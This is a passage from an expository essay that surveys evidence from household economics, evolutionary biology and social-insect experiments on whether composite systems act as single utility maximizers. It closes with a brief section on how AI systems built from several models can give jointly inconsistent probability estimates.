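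A merchant who can store food could still collect the $3 with both spouses' consent. In the first week, the merchant would sell them that week's basket from stock for $12 and buy the second week's basket for $10.50. In the second week, the merchant would sell them that basket for $12 and restock the first one for $10.50. The spouses have no reason to object, because the shop charges the same prices. They end up no worse off than they would without the merchant, who earns only the money they could have saved. Vetoes protect the couple from money pumps that lead them in a circle, but don't prevent this waste.

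### What couples' purchases show

Couples in which the wife earns more may differ in other ways from couples in which the husband does, so comparing the two groups isn't enough to test income pooling. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, instead studied a British reform of the late 1970s, after which a sizable payment for children went to wives. Under the unitary model, moving this money from husbands to wives should not have changed what families bought. But spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's. Married couples without children, whom the reform did not affect, showed no similar shift.

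This counts against the unitary model but not against efficiency, because the reform could have given wives more weight. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both models on a series of Canadian spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. If a poor choice of equations or bad data had caused the asymmetry, it would probably have appeared among people living alone too. For two-person households, they also rejected income pooling but did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

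Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene (2014) tested efficiency in another way in Mexico, where a government program paid cash to mothers. Suppose two factors, such as receiving the grant and having many relatives nearby, affect a couple's purchases only by changing *μ*. If the grant changes *μ* twice as much as the relatives do, it must also change spending on every good twice as much. Attanasio and Lechene did not reject this restriction. Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea (2024), in *Efficiency in Household Decision Making*, list studies of consumption in eight countries, from the United States to Burkina Faso, that also failed to reject models based on efficiency.

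One of these used Russian data and a method, developed by Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen, that doesn't require an equation for the couple's demand. Roughly, it tests whether we can divide each purchase between two people so that a utility function fits each person's share. The couple in the example pass, because we can assign all the cheese to the wife and all the fruit to the husband. She bought 4.5 pounds of cheese when she could have bought 3, and bought 3 pounds only when she couldn't afford 4.5.

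A couple can pass this test easily. If we can sort their shopping trips into two groups, each of which a single utility maximizer could have produced, we can suppose that the wife consumed everything from one group and the husband everything from the other. Any record of just two trips therefore passes. The couple's purchases may fit the collective model even if the couple chose carelessly and never bargained.

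To make up for missing information about individuals, researchers often assume that married people have the same tastes as single people. Hubner (2026) tests this assumption in *It's complicated*. In the simplest version, Apollo and Athena are single, and Zeus and Hera are married. We can infer Apollo's and Athena's preferences from what they buy, but we see only the joint purchases of Zeus and Hera. Hubner asks whether the couple's choices would make sense if Zeus had Apollo's preferences and Hera had Athena's. If tastes don't depend on being in a couple, a whole population should contain enough singles of each type to match the partners in couples, after allowing for non-random pairing.

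Hubner rejected the assumption that people have the same preferences when single as they do in a couple, using Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. This doesn't undermine Browning and Chiappori's findings, because they tested singles and couples separately. But it means that we can't always learn what the members of a group want by studying similar people outside it.

### How large the pumps are

A statistical test can reject the unitary model even if couples lose very little money by departing from it. To measure the loss, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed the money-pump index. For a cycle of *n* purchases, where a shopper buys basket *x*ₖ at prices *p*ₖ, it is

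MPI = Σ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ

with *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*₁. For the couple with the cheese and fruit it is 3/24, or 12.5%. They used supermarket scanner records of the food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city from 1991 to 1993, grouped into 26 periods of four weeks.

About 80% of the households (395) had at least one pair of periods in which they bought different baskets, though each time they could have afforded the other one. But the typical household had only 2 such pairs out of 325, and the average index was about 6% of the spending involved, or about $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Coupons make the recorded prices slightly wrong, and Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that such errors explained all the violations. When they assumed errors one fifth as large, about 5% of the violations became too big to explain this way.

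We can't tell from these records which member of a household chose each item, but we can do a rough check. If one utility function governed some of a household's purchases and a different one governed the rest, even small price changes could produce a pump, and the index would be larger the more the two functions differed. Echenique and colleagues found more severe violations in smaller households, as well as in older, poorer and less educated ones. If disagreement between members were the main source of these pumps, violations would probably be worse in larger households, where more people can take turns doing the shopping. So disagreement is unlikely to be the main source, although smaller households may also have less regular shopping habits.

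The index has limits as a measure of irrationality. Someone who buys twice as much festive food in December, when it costs twice as much, creates a money pump in the broad sense that Lanier and colleagues use, but may simply enjoy it more at that time of year. Echenique and colleagues avoid this case by counting only cycles in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket at every step. There are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles for 26 periods, so they searched only for cycles of up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title, proposed using the largest and smallest index for each household, because a computer can find these quickly.

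### Money that couples leave unclaimed

The best-known evidence against efficiency comes from Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives often farm separate plots. Christopher Udry found in 1996 that households put more labor and fertilizer into husbands' plots than into similar plots controlled by their wives. Because each extra bag of fertilizer adds less than the last, moving some of it to the wives' plots would have produced more food in total. Udry estimated that households lost about 6% of their output this way. They could have shared the extra output so that everyone had more.

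Choukhmane and colleagues note other explanations. Women may have less secure rights to their land, which makes investing in it less attractive for the whole household. The differences could also reflect errors in measuring the plots and their inputs.

Retirement savings provide a cleaner test, because we can calculate the efficient choice without knowing what either spouse likes. Many American employers add money to a worker's retirement account in proportion to what the worker contributes, up to a limit. Suppose the wife's employer adds a dollar for every dollar, the husband's adds 50 cents, and both stop after the first $1,000 of contributions. The couple want to save $1,200:

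| | Wife contributes | Husband contributes | Employers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without coordination | $600 | $600 | $900 |
| With coordination | $1,000 | $200 | $1,100 |

The extra $200 costs them nothing. US law also gives both spouses a claim to the money. Contributions made during the marriage count as marital property in a divorce, and if one spouse dies, the other inherits the account unless they have agreed otherwise.

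Choukhmane and colleagues linked the rules of thousands of retirement plans to tax records. In their main sample of nearly 185,000 couples, 19.3% missed some of the money available from their employers. These couples lost an average of $757 a year, although half lost less than about $383. When the researchers paired each worker with a stranger similar to their actual spouse, 33% of these artificial couples missed some money. Real couples therefore coordinate to some extent, but many of the roughly 80% who missed nothing may have done so by luck, for example because both spouses already contributed enough to get the full amount from their employers.

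The published version, *Efficiency in Household Decision-Making* (Choukhmane, Goodman and O'Dea, 2025), reports that the problem persists and that none of inertia, automatic enrollment or simple rules of thumb can explain it. Trust seems to matter. Couples with a mortgage were 2.4 percentage points less likely to miss money than similar couples without one, and couples who later divorced were 1.8 points more likely to. In a survey of 1,000 married people with a retirement plan, about 40% chose an inefficient split in a hypothetical example, roughly half of them deliberately and half by accident. Among those who thought each spouse would keep their own account after a divorce, 51% chose an inefficient split, compared with 37% of those who expected to divide the accounts or share them in some other way.

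Some spouses would also pay to hide their earnings from their partner. In an experiment in Kenya, Hoel, Jain and Singh (2026, *Show You the Money*) found that 36% of wives and 26% of husbands would give up income to do so, while 20% of wives and 31% of husbands would pay to reveal their earnings. The collective model assumes that the couple have already found every gain they could share, which is difficult if one of them doesn't know how much money there is.

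We can't tell from missed gains like these whether a couple has a utility function, because even a couple who agree perfectly about what they want can misunderstand their retirement plans.

### Promises over a marriage

A couple can have a good agreement even if the weights on each spouse's utility change over time. Under Critch's arrangement for people who disagree about the future, the weights change by a rule that everyone accepted in advance. In a marriage, they may change because one spouse can now credibly threaten to leave.

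Economists distinguish three degrees of commitment between spouses. With full commitment, they agree on a plan when they marry and keep to it. With no commitment, they bargain again in every period. With limited commitment, they keep to the plan until one of them would be better off leaving, and then change it just enough to make that person willing to stay.

Suppose a couple has $100 a week to divide, and each spouse would have the equivalent of $30 alone. They begin with $50 each. The wife is then offered a job in another city that would give her $60 if she left, but the offer later expires. If they bargain afresh, each gets what they would have alone plus half of whatever remains. The wife receives:

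| | Before the offer | During the offer | After it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Limited commitment | $50 | $60 | $60 |
| No commitment | $50 | $65 | $50 |

With limited commitment, the wife keeps the $60. The husband still prefers $40 to the $30 he would have alone, so neither can force another change. The couple divides the money differently before and after the offer, even though their circumstances are the same. This is path dependence, and the earlier job offer is a hidden state like those in Wentworth's account of markets.

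Changes in the spouses' prospects can help tell the possibilities in the table apart. If current changes affect the spouses' shares, the spouses don't have full commitment. If past changes still affect their shares, they have some commitment. In 2007, Maurizio Mazzocco introduced limited commitment into family economics and rejected full commitment using American consumption data. Later studies also rejected full commitment, using American data on inheritances and Japanese data on consumption, time use and pensions.

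Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, extended these tests to 39,804 couples in 15 European countries, looking at how many hours each spouse worked after unexpected wage changes. An unexpected raise should give its recipient more say, which they can use to take more leisure. With limited commitment, a raise last year should therefore make that spouse work less this year and their partner work more, after allowing for the couple's wealth and this year's wages.

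Chiappori and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment in every country except Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, where they couldn't reject full commitment. They didn't reject limited commitment anywhere, except perhaps marginally in Greece. The clearest support for it came from Austria, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania, where a spouse's past raises generally went with fewer hours now. This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, because effects in the wrong direction could have led the researchers to reject limited commitment. But many of the individual estimates are imprecise, so the test may have failed to reject it only because the data are noisy. The sample also includes only couples in which both partners work.

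Other evidence is less clear. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) found that couples' purchases were consistent with fixed weights, after allowing for errors in the data. In that model, couples with fixed weights can still make inconsistent plans, because the spouses may differ in patience. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found only limited changes in decision-making power within households during a guaranteed income experiment. This could happen under limited commitment if the payments didn't make leaving attractive enough to force a new agreement.

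The findings on commitment are some evidence against the view that components will contract until they have one utility function. Spouses have strong reasons to make such a contract, since it would let them insure each other fully against bad luck, and they have years to work it out. But the law won't enforce a promise never to divorce, and many people wouldn't want it to, because the right to leave protects them from a bad marriage. Their agreements therefore remain partial. The findings don't show what would happen if the parties could bind themselves completely.

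### Weak pressure from outside

Households also tell us little about what strong pressure against exploitation would do. In Echenique and colleagues' study, the person who collects the money is "a fictional character". The couple with the cheese and fruit might lose $3 to a single merchant, but if enough merchants competed to sell them the same baskets, the price of each basket would fall toward $10.50 and the couple would keep most of the $3.

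Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind for competitive economies in which people's preferences can change over time and people can be wrong about how they will behave later. A monopolist could exploit some of them, but in a competitive equilibrium nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The absence of Dutch books therefore doesn't show that people have standard preferences. A household can stay incoherent for decades because competition among sellers protects it.

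Households face one kind of selection, because couples can separate. Couples who missed out on retirement money were somewhat more likely to divorce later, but losing the money probably wasn't the reason, since mistrust could have caused both the loss and the divorce. Even if wasteful couples separated more often, this wouldn't favor couples with a single utility function. A couple who adjust how much weight each partner's preferences get whenever one of them is tempted to leave may stay together longer than a couple who stick to their original plan.

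The evidence from households is best read as a counterexample to the claim that a group must become a single utility maximizer to function. Couples can share a home, raise children and make mostly efficient purchases while the weight each spouse's preferences get changes with their circumstances. The evidence is weaker on how common this is among other composite systems. Spouses usually care about each other, know a lot about each other's wants and deal with each other every day, so they can reach efficient decisions more easily than strangers can. Other groups could therefore be less efficient than a couple. But spouses also have fewer ways to enforce agreements than two companies with lawyers, so some other groups could come closer to having one utility function.

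## Natural selection on wholes and on parts

An animal that wastes food may starve or leave fewer offspring, whereas couples who waste money rarely die out because of it. Wentworth's 2019 argument assumed that natural selection would remove systems that use up resources only to end up where they started. Whether selection removes them depends on which unit bears the loss.

Suppose an ant colony has cyclic preferences among three nests and keeps moving from one to the next, losing some of its young on each move. The colony raises fewer new queens and males, which are related to every ant in it, so genes that cause the moving become rarer. Now suppose a gene in a male mouse destroys the sperm that don't carry it. The mouse has fewer offspring, but nearly all of them inherit the gene, so it can spread. The loss falls on the mouse and his other genes. The level of selection, meaning the kind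 of unit whose differences in survival and reproduction drive the change, is the colony in the first case and the gene in the second.

### Change within groups and between them

Selection can work in opposite directions at two levels at once. In a hypothetical population of two groups of 100 individuals, cooperators help everyone in their group and defectors don't help. If a share *f* of a group cooperates, each defector in it leaves 1 + 2*f* offspring, and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because helping reduces its own reproduction.

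| | Cooperators before | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 80 × 2.4 = 192 | 20 × 2.6 = 52 | 78.7% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 20 × 1.2 = 24 | 80 × 1.4 = 112 | 17.6% |
| Both groups | 50% | 216 | 164 | 56.8% |

Cooperators lose ground in each group but gain overall, because the group with more of them grows to 244 and the other grows only to 136. George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two effects. For groups of equal size it is

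*w̄* · Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E(*W*ₖ · Δ*Z*ₖ)

where *Z*ₖ is the share of cooperators in group *k*, *W*ₖ is the average number of offspring per member of that group, *w̄* is the average for everyone, and Δ*z̄* is the overall change in the share of cooperators. The first term on the right measures how much faster groups with more cooperators grow, and here it is 0.162. The second measures the change inside the groups, and here it is −0.032. Dividing by *w̄*, which is 1.9, gives a gain of 8.5 percentage points between groups and a loss of 1.7 points within them.

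The gain won't last unless the groups stay different. If all the offspring mix and form two new groups with 56.8% cooperators in each, there is nothing for selection between groups to work on, and the share falls to 54.4% in the next generation. With these numbers, cooperators increase if and only if

*r* × 2 > 0.2

where *r* is the fraction of all the variation that lies between groups. In the example *r* is 0.36. Biologists call this quantity relatedness, and the inequality is a form of Hamilton's rule, which says that helping spreads if its benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds its cost. If *r* is 1, every group contains only one type, and a member can't gain at the expense of others in the group who carry a different gene.

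A positive first term in Price's equation doesn't prove that groups matter, because the equation only divides up the change without identifying its cause. Suppose disease-resistant animals leave two offspring each, other animals leave one, and no animal affects another. A herd of 100 will grow to 180 if 80% of its animals are resistant, and to 120 if 20% are. If the herds differ enough in this way, the equation attributes most of the resulting change to differences between herds, although each animal would have done just as well alone. The philosopher Samir Okasha discussed this problem in a 2006 book on the levels of selection. To find out whether a herd is a unit of selection, we also have to know how its members affect one another.

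### How new individuals formed

Cells, bodies and insect colonies all began as groups. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of major transitions in evolution. In many of them, units that had reproduced separately could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Richard Michod describes such a transition as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. Once some cells specialize in reproduction and others in keeping the body alive, neither kind can leave descendants on its own, and we can no longer calculate the body's fitness by averaging the fitness of its cells. Okasha adds that a theory of these transitions can't take the levels of organization for granted, because it has to explain how they arose.

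*The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, which join relatives, and egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. The cells of a body are relatives, so a skin cell can give up reproduction and still have its genes passed on by an egg. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, weren't related to the cells they lived in, so both partners had to go on reproducing.

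In either case, the new whole lasts only if its components have few ways to gain at its expense. The most basic safeguard is fair meiosis. An animal has two copies of most of its genes, and each sperm or egg normally has an even chance of getting either one. A gene can then outdo its partner copy only by helping the animal. Suppose a gene breaks this rule and gets into 90% of its carriers' offspring, but makes carriers 30% less fertile. While it is rare, it still spreads, because its copies multiply (0.9/0.5) × 0.7 = 1.26 times as fast as an ordinary gene's. But a gene on another chromosome that restores the even chance will also spread, because it gains from the recovered fertility and had no share in the unfair advantage. In 1971, Egbert Leigh compared the genes to a parliament whose members combine to stop any one of them from harming the rest.

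Mitochondria have their own genes and multiply inside the cell. If they came from both parents, the two lines would compete, and the one that copied itself faster could take over even if it supplied less energy. In most animals and plants, mitochondria come from only one parent, usually the mother, so those in a cell are nearly identical.

Starting from a single cell gives most bodies a further safeguard. Suppose a tenth of an animal's cells carry a mutation that makes them grow at the expense of the others. If the animal reproduced by shedding clumps of 100 mixed cells, most of its offspring would also start with about 10% mutants, which could increase again. If each offspring instead grows from one cell, about a tenth consist entirely of mutants, which have no normal cells to exploit, and the rest start with no mutants. This bottleneck moves all the variation from within bodies to between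 them, which raises *r* to 1.

Early in life, many animals also set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does this after four cell divisions. A mutation that arises later in its skin or muscles dies with the worm, no matter how fast the mutant cells divide.

In *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae to test whether these two safeguards allow more complex bodies. Lineages that separate their reproductive cells early had more cell types, after controlling for the number of cells. But a strict single-cell bottleneck was related to neither the number of cells nor the number of types. The result for early separation depends heavily on animals. Howe and colleagues estimate that the trait arose only once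 in animals, so other features of the same animals could be responsible. Plants and fungi never separate these cells early, and many can regrow from fragments, yet an oak is a large and well-organized whole. The theory is better at explaining how conflict can be suppressed than at predicting which organisms will become complex.

These safeguards also explain why, as Soares's dialogue notes, the pancreas and the thalamus don't make side deals over the body's energy. Their cells carry almost the same genes and have no descendants outside the body, so they have nothing to gain from such deals. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke 2023) makes a similar point about reproductive cells and the rest of the body. An animal has to divide its resources between survival and reproduction, but this is a trade-off and not a conflict, because the same division is best for both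 kinds of cell. Alice and Bob needed a contract because they wanted different things, but selection can unify a body by giving its parts almost the same interests.

### Workers that destroy each other's eggs

The members of an insect colony are less alike. In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilized eggs and males from unfertilized ones, so a worker who has never mated can still have sons. She shares half her genes with a son and, on average, a quarter with a brother. If her mother mated with *n* males who fathered equal numbers of workers, her average relatedness to another worker's son is

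1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen mated once, 0.25 if she mated twice, and 0.15 if she mated ten times. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so a worker's genes do best if she lays eggs herself and stops the other workers from doing so.

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, reported that workers do stop one another, by removing eggs that other workers have laid. In early experiments, researchers used forceps to move eggs into test cells, mostly in unrelated colonies. Workers killed about 98% of the worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's, which would be a serious mistake. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* found that the handling had exaggerated the loss of the queen's eggs. When her eggs stayed where she had laid them, workers removed only 9.6% of those in cells for males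 and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. Within three days, the queen had refilled 85% of the emptied male cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells, so fewer than 2% of cells of either kind remained without an egg.

Policing also discourages workers from laying eggs. If 98% of her eggs will die, a worker has to lay 50 for one to survive, and she could spend that effort raising her mother's young. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) used a model to show that this can explain why so few workers lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, then compared 10 species of social wasps and the honeybee, and found that a smaller proportion of workers lay eggs where policing is more effective. In the great majority of honeybee colonies, about 99.9% of adult males are the queen's sons. Policing plays the same role in the colony as the contract did for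 David and John, but it doesn't require the bees' agreement.

Relatedness can't be the whole explanation for policing. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) summarizes evidence that workers also police because workers who lay eggs do less work, which makes the colony less efficient. Efficiency doesn't explain everything either. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that Florida carpenter ant workers destroy worker-laid eggs in large colonies but leave them alone in young ones, even though relatedness stays the same as a colony grows and egg-laying should harm a young colony the most. Workers in young colonies seem not to reproduce, so they may have nothing to police.

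Some colonies never achieve this degree of control. Workers produce most of the males in one Central American bumblebee, according to *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*. In the related species *Bombus terrestris*, the queen produces most of the males and keeps workers from reproducing until the last stage of the colony's life. During that stage, she and the workers attack each other and eat eggs, and workers sometimes kill her.

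Biologists disagree about how much such conflict mattered when colonies first evolved. Jacobus Boomsma argues that it mattered very little, because colonies with specialized workers descend from families in which the mother had one mate for life. A daughter in such a family is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so she does better by helping as soon as she can raise slightly more siblings than offspring. All her sisters are in the same position. Bourke accepts this but points out that the family can still disagree about who should be queen. In a species where both sexes have two copies of each gene, the relatedness values are:

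| | To the old queen's young | To a new queen's young, if one worker takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Old queen | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Worker who takes over | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other workers | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A worker who takes over the colony harms every other member at no loss to herself. If the old queen is likely to die soon, a worker also gains by keeping the ability to mate and replace her. This ability is most useful in a small colony, where she has few competitors, and the first colonies were small. Boomsma answers that daughters in the ancestral families never mated while they lived at home, and Bourke replies that this has not been established. Both agree that this conflict would not have arisen among the cells of a new body, because they are clones.

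### Where suppression fails

Many species have genes that are passed to more than the usual half of offspring. Male house mice with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype can pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. Inheritance of mitochondria from the mother also creates a conflict, because a male's mitochondria are not passed on. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop pollen production, and genes in the cell's nucleus restore it.

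A body grows through an enormous number of cell divisions, some of which introduce mutations. In cancer, a line of cells that divides faster than its neighbors will spread even if it kills the body. The line usually dies with the body, but a tumor that spreads between dogs during mating has outlived its first host by thousands of years. It has become a separate lineage, and selection favors its ability to infect other dogs.

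Boomsma argues that conflict within an established organism affects only how it distributes resources, for example between sons and daughters, and not how it obtains them. Cancer is a strong counterexample. So are bee and wasp workers that work less because they may soon lay eggs, and larvae that develop into queens when the colony needs workers. Bourke also warns against judging from surviving species, because we can't study the lineages that conflict destroyed.

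Selection is therefore likely to unify a whole if wholes reproduce, differ in ways their offspring inherit, and compete with one another, while their components are nearly identical or can reproduce only through the whole. If the components differ, something has to keep them from benefiting from selfish behavior, without burdening the whole too much. The relative length of generations also matters, since cells can go through many generations during the life of one body. A married couple meets almost none of these conditions. Couples don't produce new couples that inherit their way of making decisions, and each spouse can leave and do well alone.

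### Organisms as maximizers

Biologists often explain an animal's behavior by asking what it would do if it were trying to maximize its fitness. Since the late 1990s, Alan Grafen has worked to justify this practice mathematically. He uses inclusive fitness, which is roughly an individual's own offspring plus its effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Grafen starts from Price's equation and proves links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimization problem. Under his assumptions, if every individual does as well as it can, selection has no differences to act on, and no available alternative would spread.

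Okasha thinks treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. A mouse with the *t* haplotype doesn't fully meet this condition, because the haplotype's effects on sperm serve a different goal from the mouse's other traits. Most animals come close enough to meeting it for biologists to predict a great deal about how they forage or choose mates.

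Population geneticists object that selection needn't produce the best available organism even where there is no conflict. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are resistant to malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Having one copy is best, but when two carriers have children, on average only half of the children inherit exactly one. Selection therefore can't produce a population in which everyone has one copy. Grafen's results describe what would be true of a population at an optimum, but don't guarantee that a population will reach one.

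Another difficulty is that selection can favor behavior that no utility function fits if we treat the individual as the chooser. In a simple model of a desert plant, each seed can germinate or stay dormant for a year. A seed that germinates leaves five seeds if the year is wet and none if it is dry, while a dormant seed survives. Wet and dry years are equally common.

| | Wet year | Dry year | After one of each |
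|---|---|---|---|
| All seeds germinate | × 5 | × 0 | × 0 |
| All seeds stay dormant | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Each seed germinates with a 50% chance | × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 |

The third type takes over, even though a seed that is certain to germinate leaves 2.5 seeds on average, more than a seed of any other type. Each seed of the third type in effect tosses a coin, and evolution favors the toss over getting either result for certain. If the chooser is the single seed, this violates independence, as in Diamond's case of the indivisible good. It doesn't if the chooser is the whole line of related seeds, whose average logarithm of growth is higher with the toss. So in this example the line has a utility function but the single seed doesn't.

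Even the strongest of these arguments covers only choices that recur in nature and affect reproduction. An animal may have a preference cycle that a scientist can exploit in a laboratory, but if nothing in the wild exploits it, there is no selection pressure against it. In Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the behavioral ecologist Anna Dornhaus speculated that irrational choices may persist because they are rare or do little harm, or because evolution can't easily change how the brain is built.

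Some apparent inconsistencies are useful. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) describes a model in which an animal prefers cherries to apples and apples to oranges, but should choose oranges over cherries when those are the only options. This can be the best policy if the options may change, because what is available now affects what the animal can expect to find later.

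### Bees and ants

Experiments on social insects let researchers compare the consistency of a colony's choices with that of its members' choices. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (Shafir, 1994) reports an experiment in which 15 bees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Flower A was the shallowest and held the least, and D was the deepest and held the most. Three bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but also D to A. They apparently chose the shallower flower unless the other held much more sugar water. The other 12 bees chose as if each flower had a fixed value. A forager's mistakes reduce the colony's supply of nectar, so selection acts against them mainly through the colony's success.

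In 2009, Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested whole colonies of acorn ants, which have 50 to 200 members and can live inside a single nutshell. When the nest breaks, scouts look for another, and the colony moves together. These ants like darkness and narrow entrances, so Edwards and Pratt offered 26 colonies a choice between nest A, which was dark but had a wide entrance, and nest B, which was bright but had a narrow one. About half the colonies chose each nest. They then added a decoy, for example a nest like B but even brighter. In many animals, a decoy that is clearly worse than one option makes that option more popular, but it had no effect on the colonies' choices.

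Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested whether this was due to the ants or the colony by giving the same kind of choice to lone ants and to colonies (*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*). The decoy changed which of the two good nests lone ants preferred, but colonies chose consistently with or without it.

The better explanation for this is that few scouts visit more than one nest. Pooling opinions can't explain it, because majority voting cancels random errors but amplifies an error that most voters share. If each of 101 ants has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority will make it about 98% of the time. A scout that finds one nest can judge it against a fixed standard and lead other ants there if it is good enough. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that a model of this kind reproduces how colonies choose.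 Suppose 30 scouts divide equally between A and B, and 60% of those at each nest recruit others. A decoy that attracts 10 scouts leaves six recruiters at each good nest instead of nine, which doesn't change the balance between A and B. A lone ant has to visit all three nests, and comparing them misleads it.

This protection depends on how strongly ants follow one another. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models groups whose members are more likely to join an option that already has supporters. If this feedback is strong, the group can commit to whichever option gains an early lead. The best feedback strength for choosing between two options differs from the best strength for three, so adding an option can change the group's preference between the others. In one setting of the model, 36% of the group chose the best of three options and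 32% chose each of the others, while in another 96% chose the best one. Nicolis and colleagues suggest that acorn ants keep stable preferences because their early recruitment is slow and their feedback is weak. Slime molds, which spread over food through a network of self-reinforcing tubes, have strong feedback and do change their preferences when another food is added.

Ant colonies' choices also depend on their past. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Sasaki and Pratt gave 26 colonies a series of choices between nests that differed only in their entrances, and 28 colonies a series of choices between nests that differed only in brightness. Afterward, the colonies put more weight on the feature that had distinguished the nests. In *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*, Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki (2024) let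 scouts explore two nests for several days while one gradually became darker and the other brighter. The nests were identical by the time the colony had to move. In one version, the darkening nest had become the better one before the two were made identical, and most of the 25 colonies that settled on a nest chose it. Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that the ants may simply have remembered which nest was darker the day before the two became equal.

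This is path dependence, but that alone doesn't make colonies exploitable. A nest that is getting worse may soon collapse, so its history is useful information. Two nests that look identical to the experimenter may therefore be different options for the ants, like New York from Washington and New York from Philadelphia in Wentworth's example.

Colonies can also depart from what researchers expect without being inconsistent. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) tested 10 small colonies on six pairs of nests that differed in brightness, height or entrance width. Colonies chose the nest that earlier studies had identified as better more often when the nests differed in all three ways than when they differed in one. But when only height differed, they tended to choose the lower nest, although earlier studies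 had found a preference for taller ones. The colonies may have had a consistent ranking that differed from the one the researchers assumed. Testing for a cycle in their preferences would require offering the same colonies several nests in every possible pairing, as Shafir did with bees.

### One interest and inconsistent choices

Decoys affect the choices of many animals whose cells have almost no conflict with one another. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, found that an unavailable option changed what free-ranging foragers chose. Mice also respond to food they can't reach, and *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* argues that this may be a sensible reaction to a missed opportunity. That explanation doesn't fit every case, but if it is right about the mice, their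 choices reflect a richer set of options than the experimenter counted, as with the ants' nests.

The clearest exception is *C. elegans*, a worm that sets aside its reproductive cells after four divisions. Its cells are clones of one another, so their interests are about as closely aligned as biology allows. Yet *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms offered certain doses of three attractive smells preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. It also reports that this was not a Condorcet cycle among worms that each had a consistent ranking, and traces the inconsistency to single sensory neurons, in which one smell changes the response to another.

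The same species chooses much more consistently among foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applied the test economists use on shoppers, varying how much of each food the worms could get, and found that their choices fit a utility function. Worms have to choose among foods all their lives, but they may seldom meet those three smells at exactly the doses that produce a cycle. Ant colonies have the opposite combination. Their members can have conflicting interests over who reproduces, but they all have to live in the same nest, and together they choose it more consistently than any of them would alone.

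## Coherence of AI systems built from several models

Acorn ant colonies choose nests more consistently than lone ants do, but a system built from several AI models can give contradictory answers even when each model's own answers are consistent. Suppose a system uses one model to estimate the Republican's chance of winning a two-candidate election and another to estimate the Democrat's, and both estimates are 60%. A bookie could then sell the system two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Republican wins and one that pays $1 if the Democrat wins. The system would spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whoever wins.

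Each model could still be consistent with itself, since the first might have given the Democrat 40% and the second might have given the Republican 40%. The system is in the same position as the husband and wife with the joint account. Anany Kotawala uses this example in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, which works out when such contradictions are possible and measures how often they occur.

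### When consistent parts guarantee a consistent whole

In the systems that Kotawala considers, each question belongs to one model, and the system adopts that model's answer. Kotawala proved that the whole system is guaranteed to be consistent when each model is, if and only if no constraint links questions that belong to different models. When a constraint does link such questions, each model can be consistent while their combined answers violate the constraint, as with the two 60% forecasts. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

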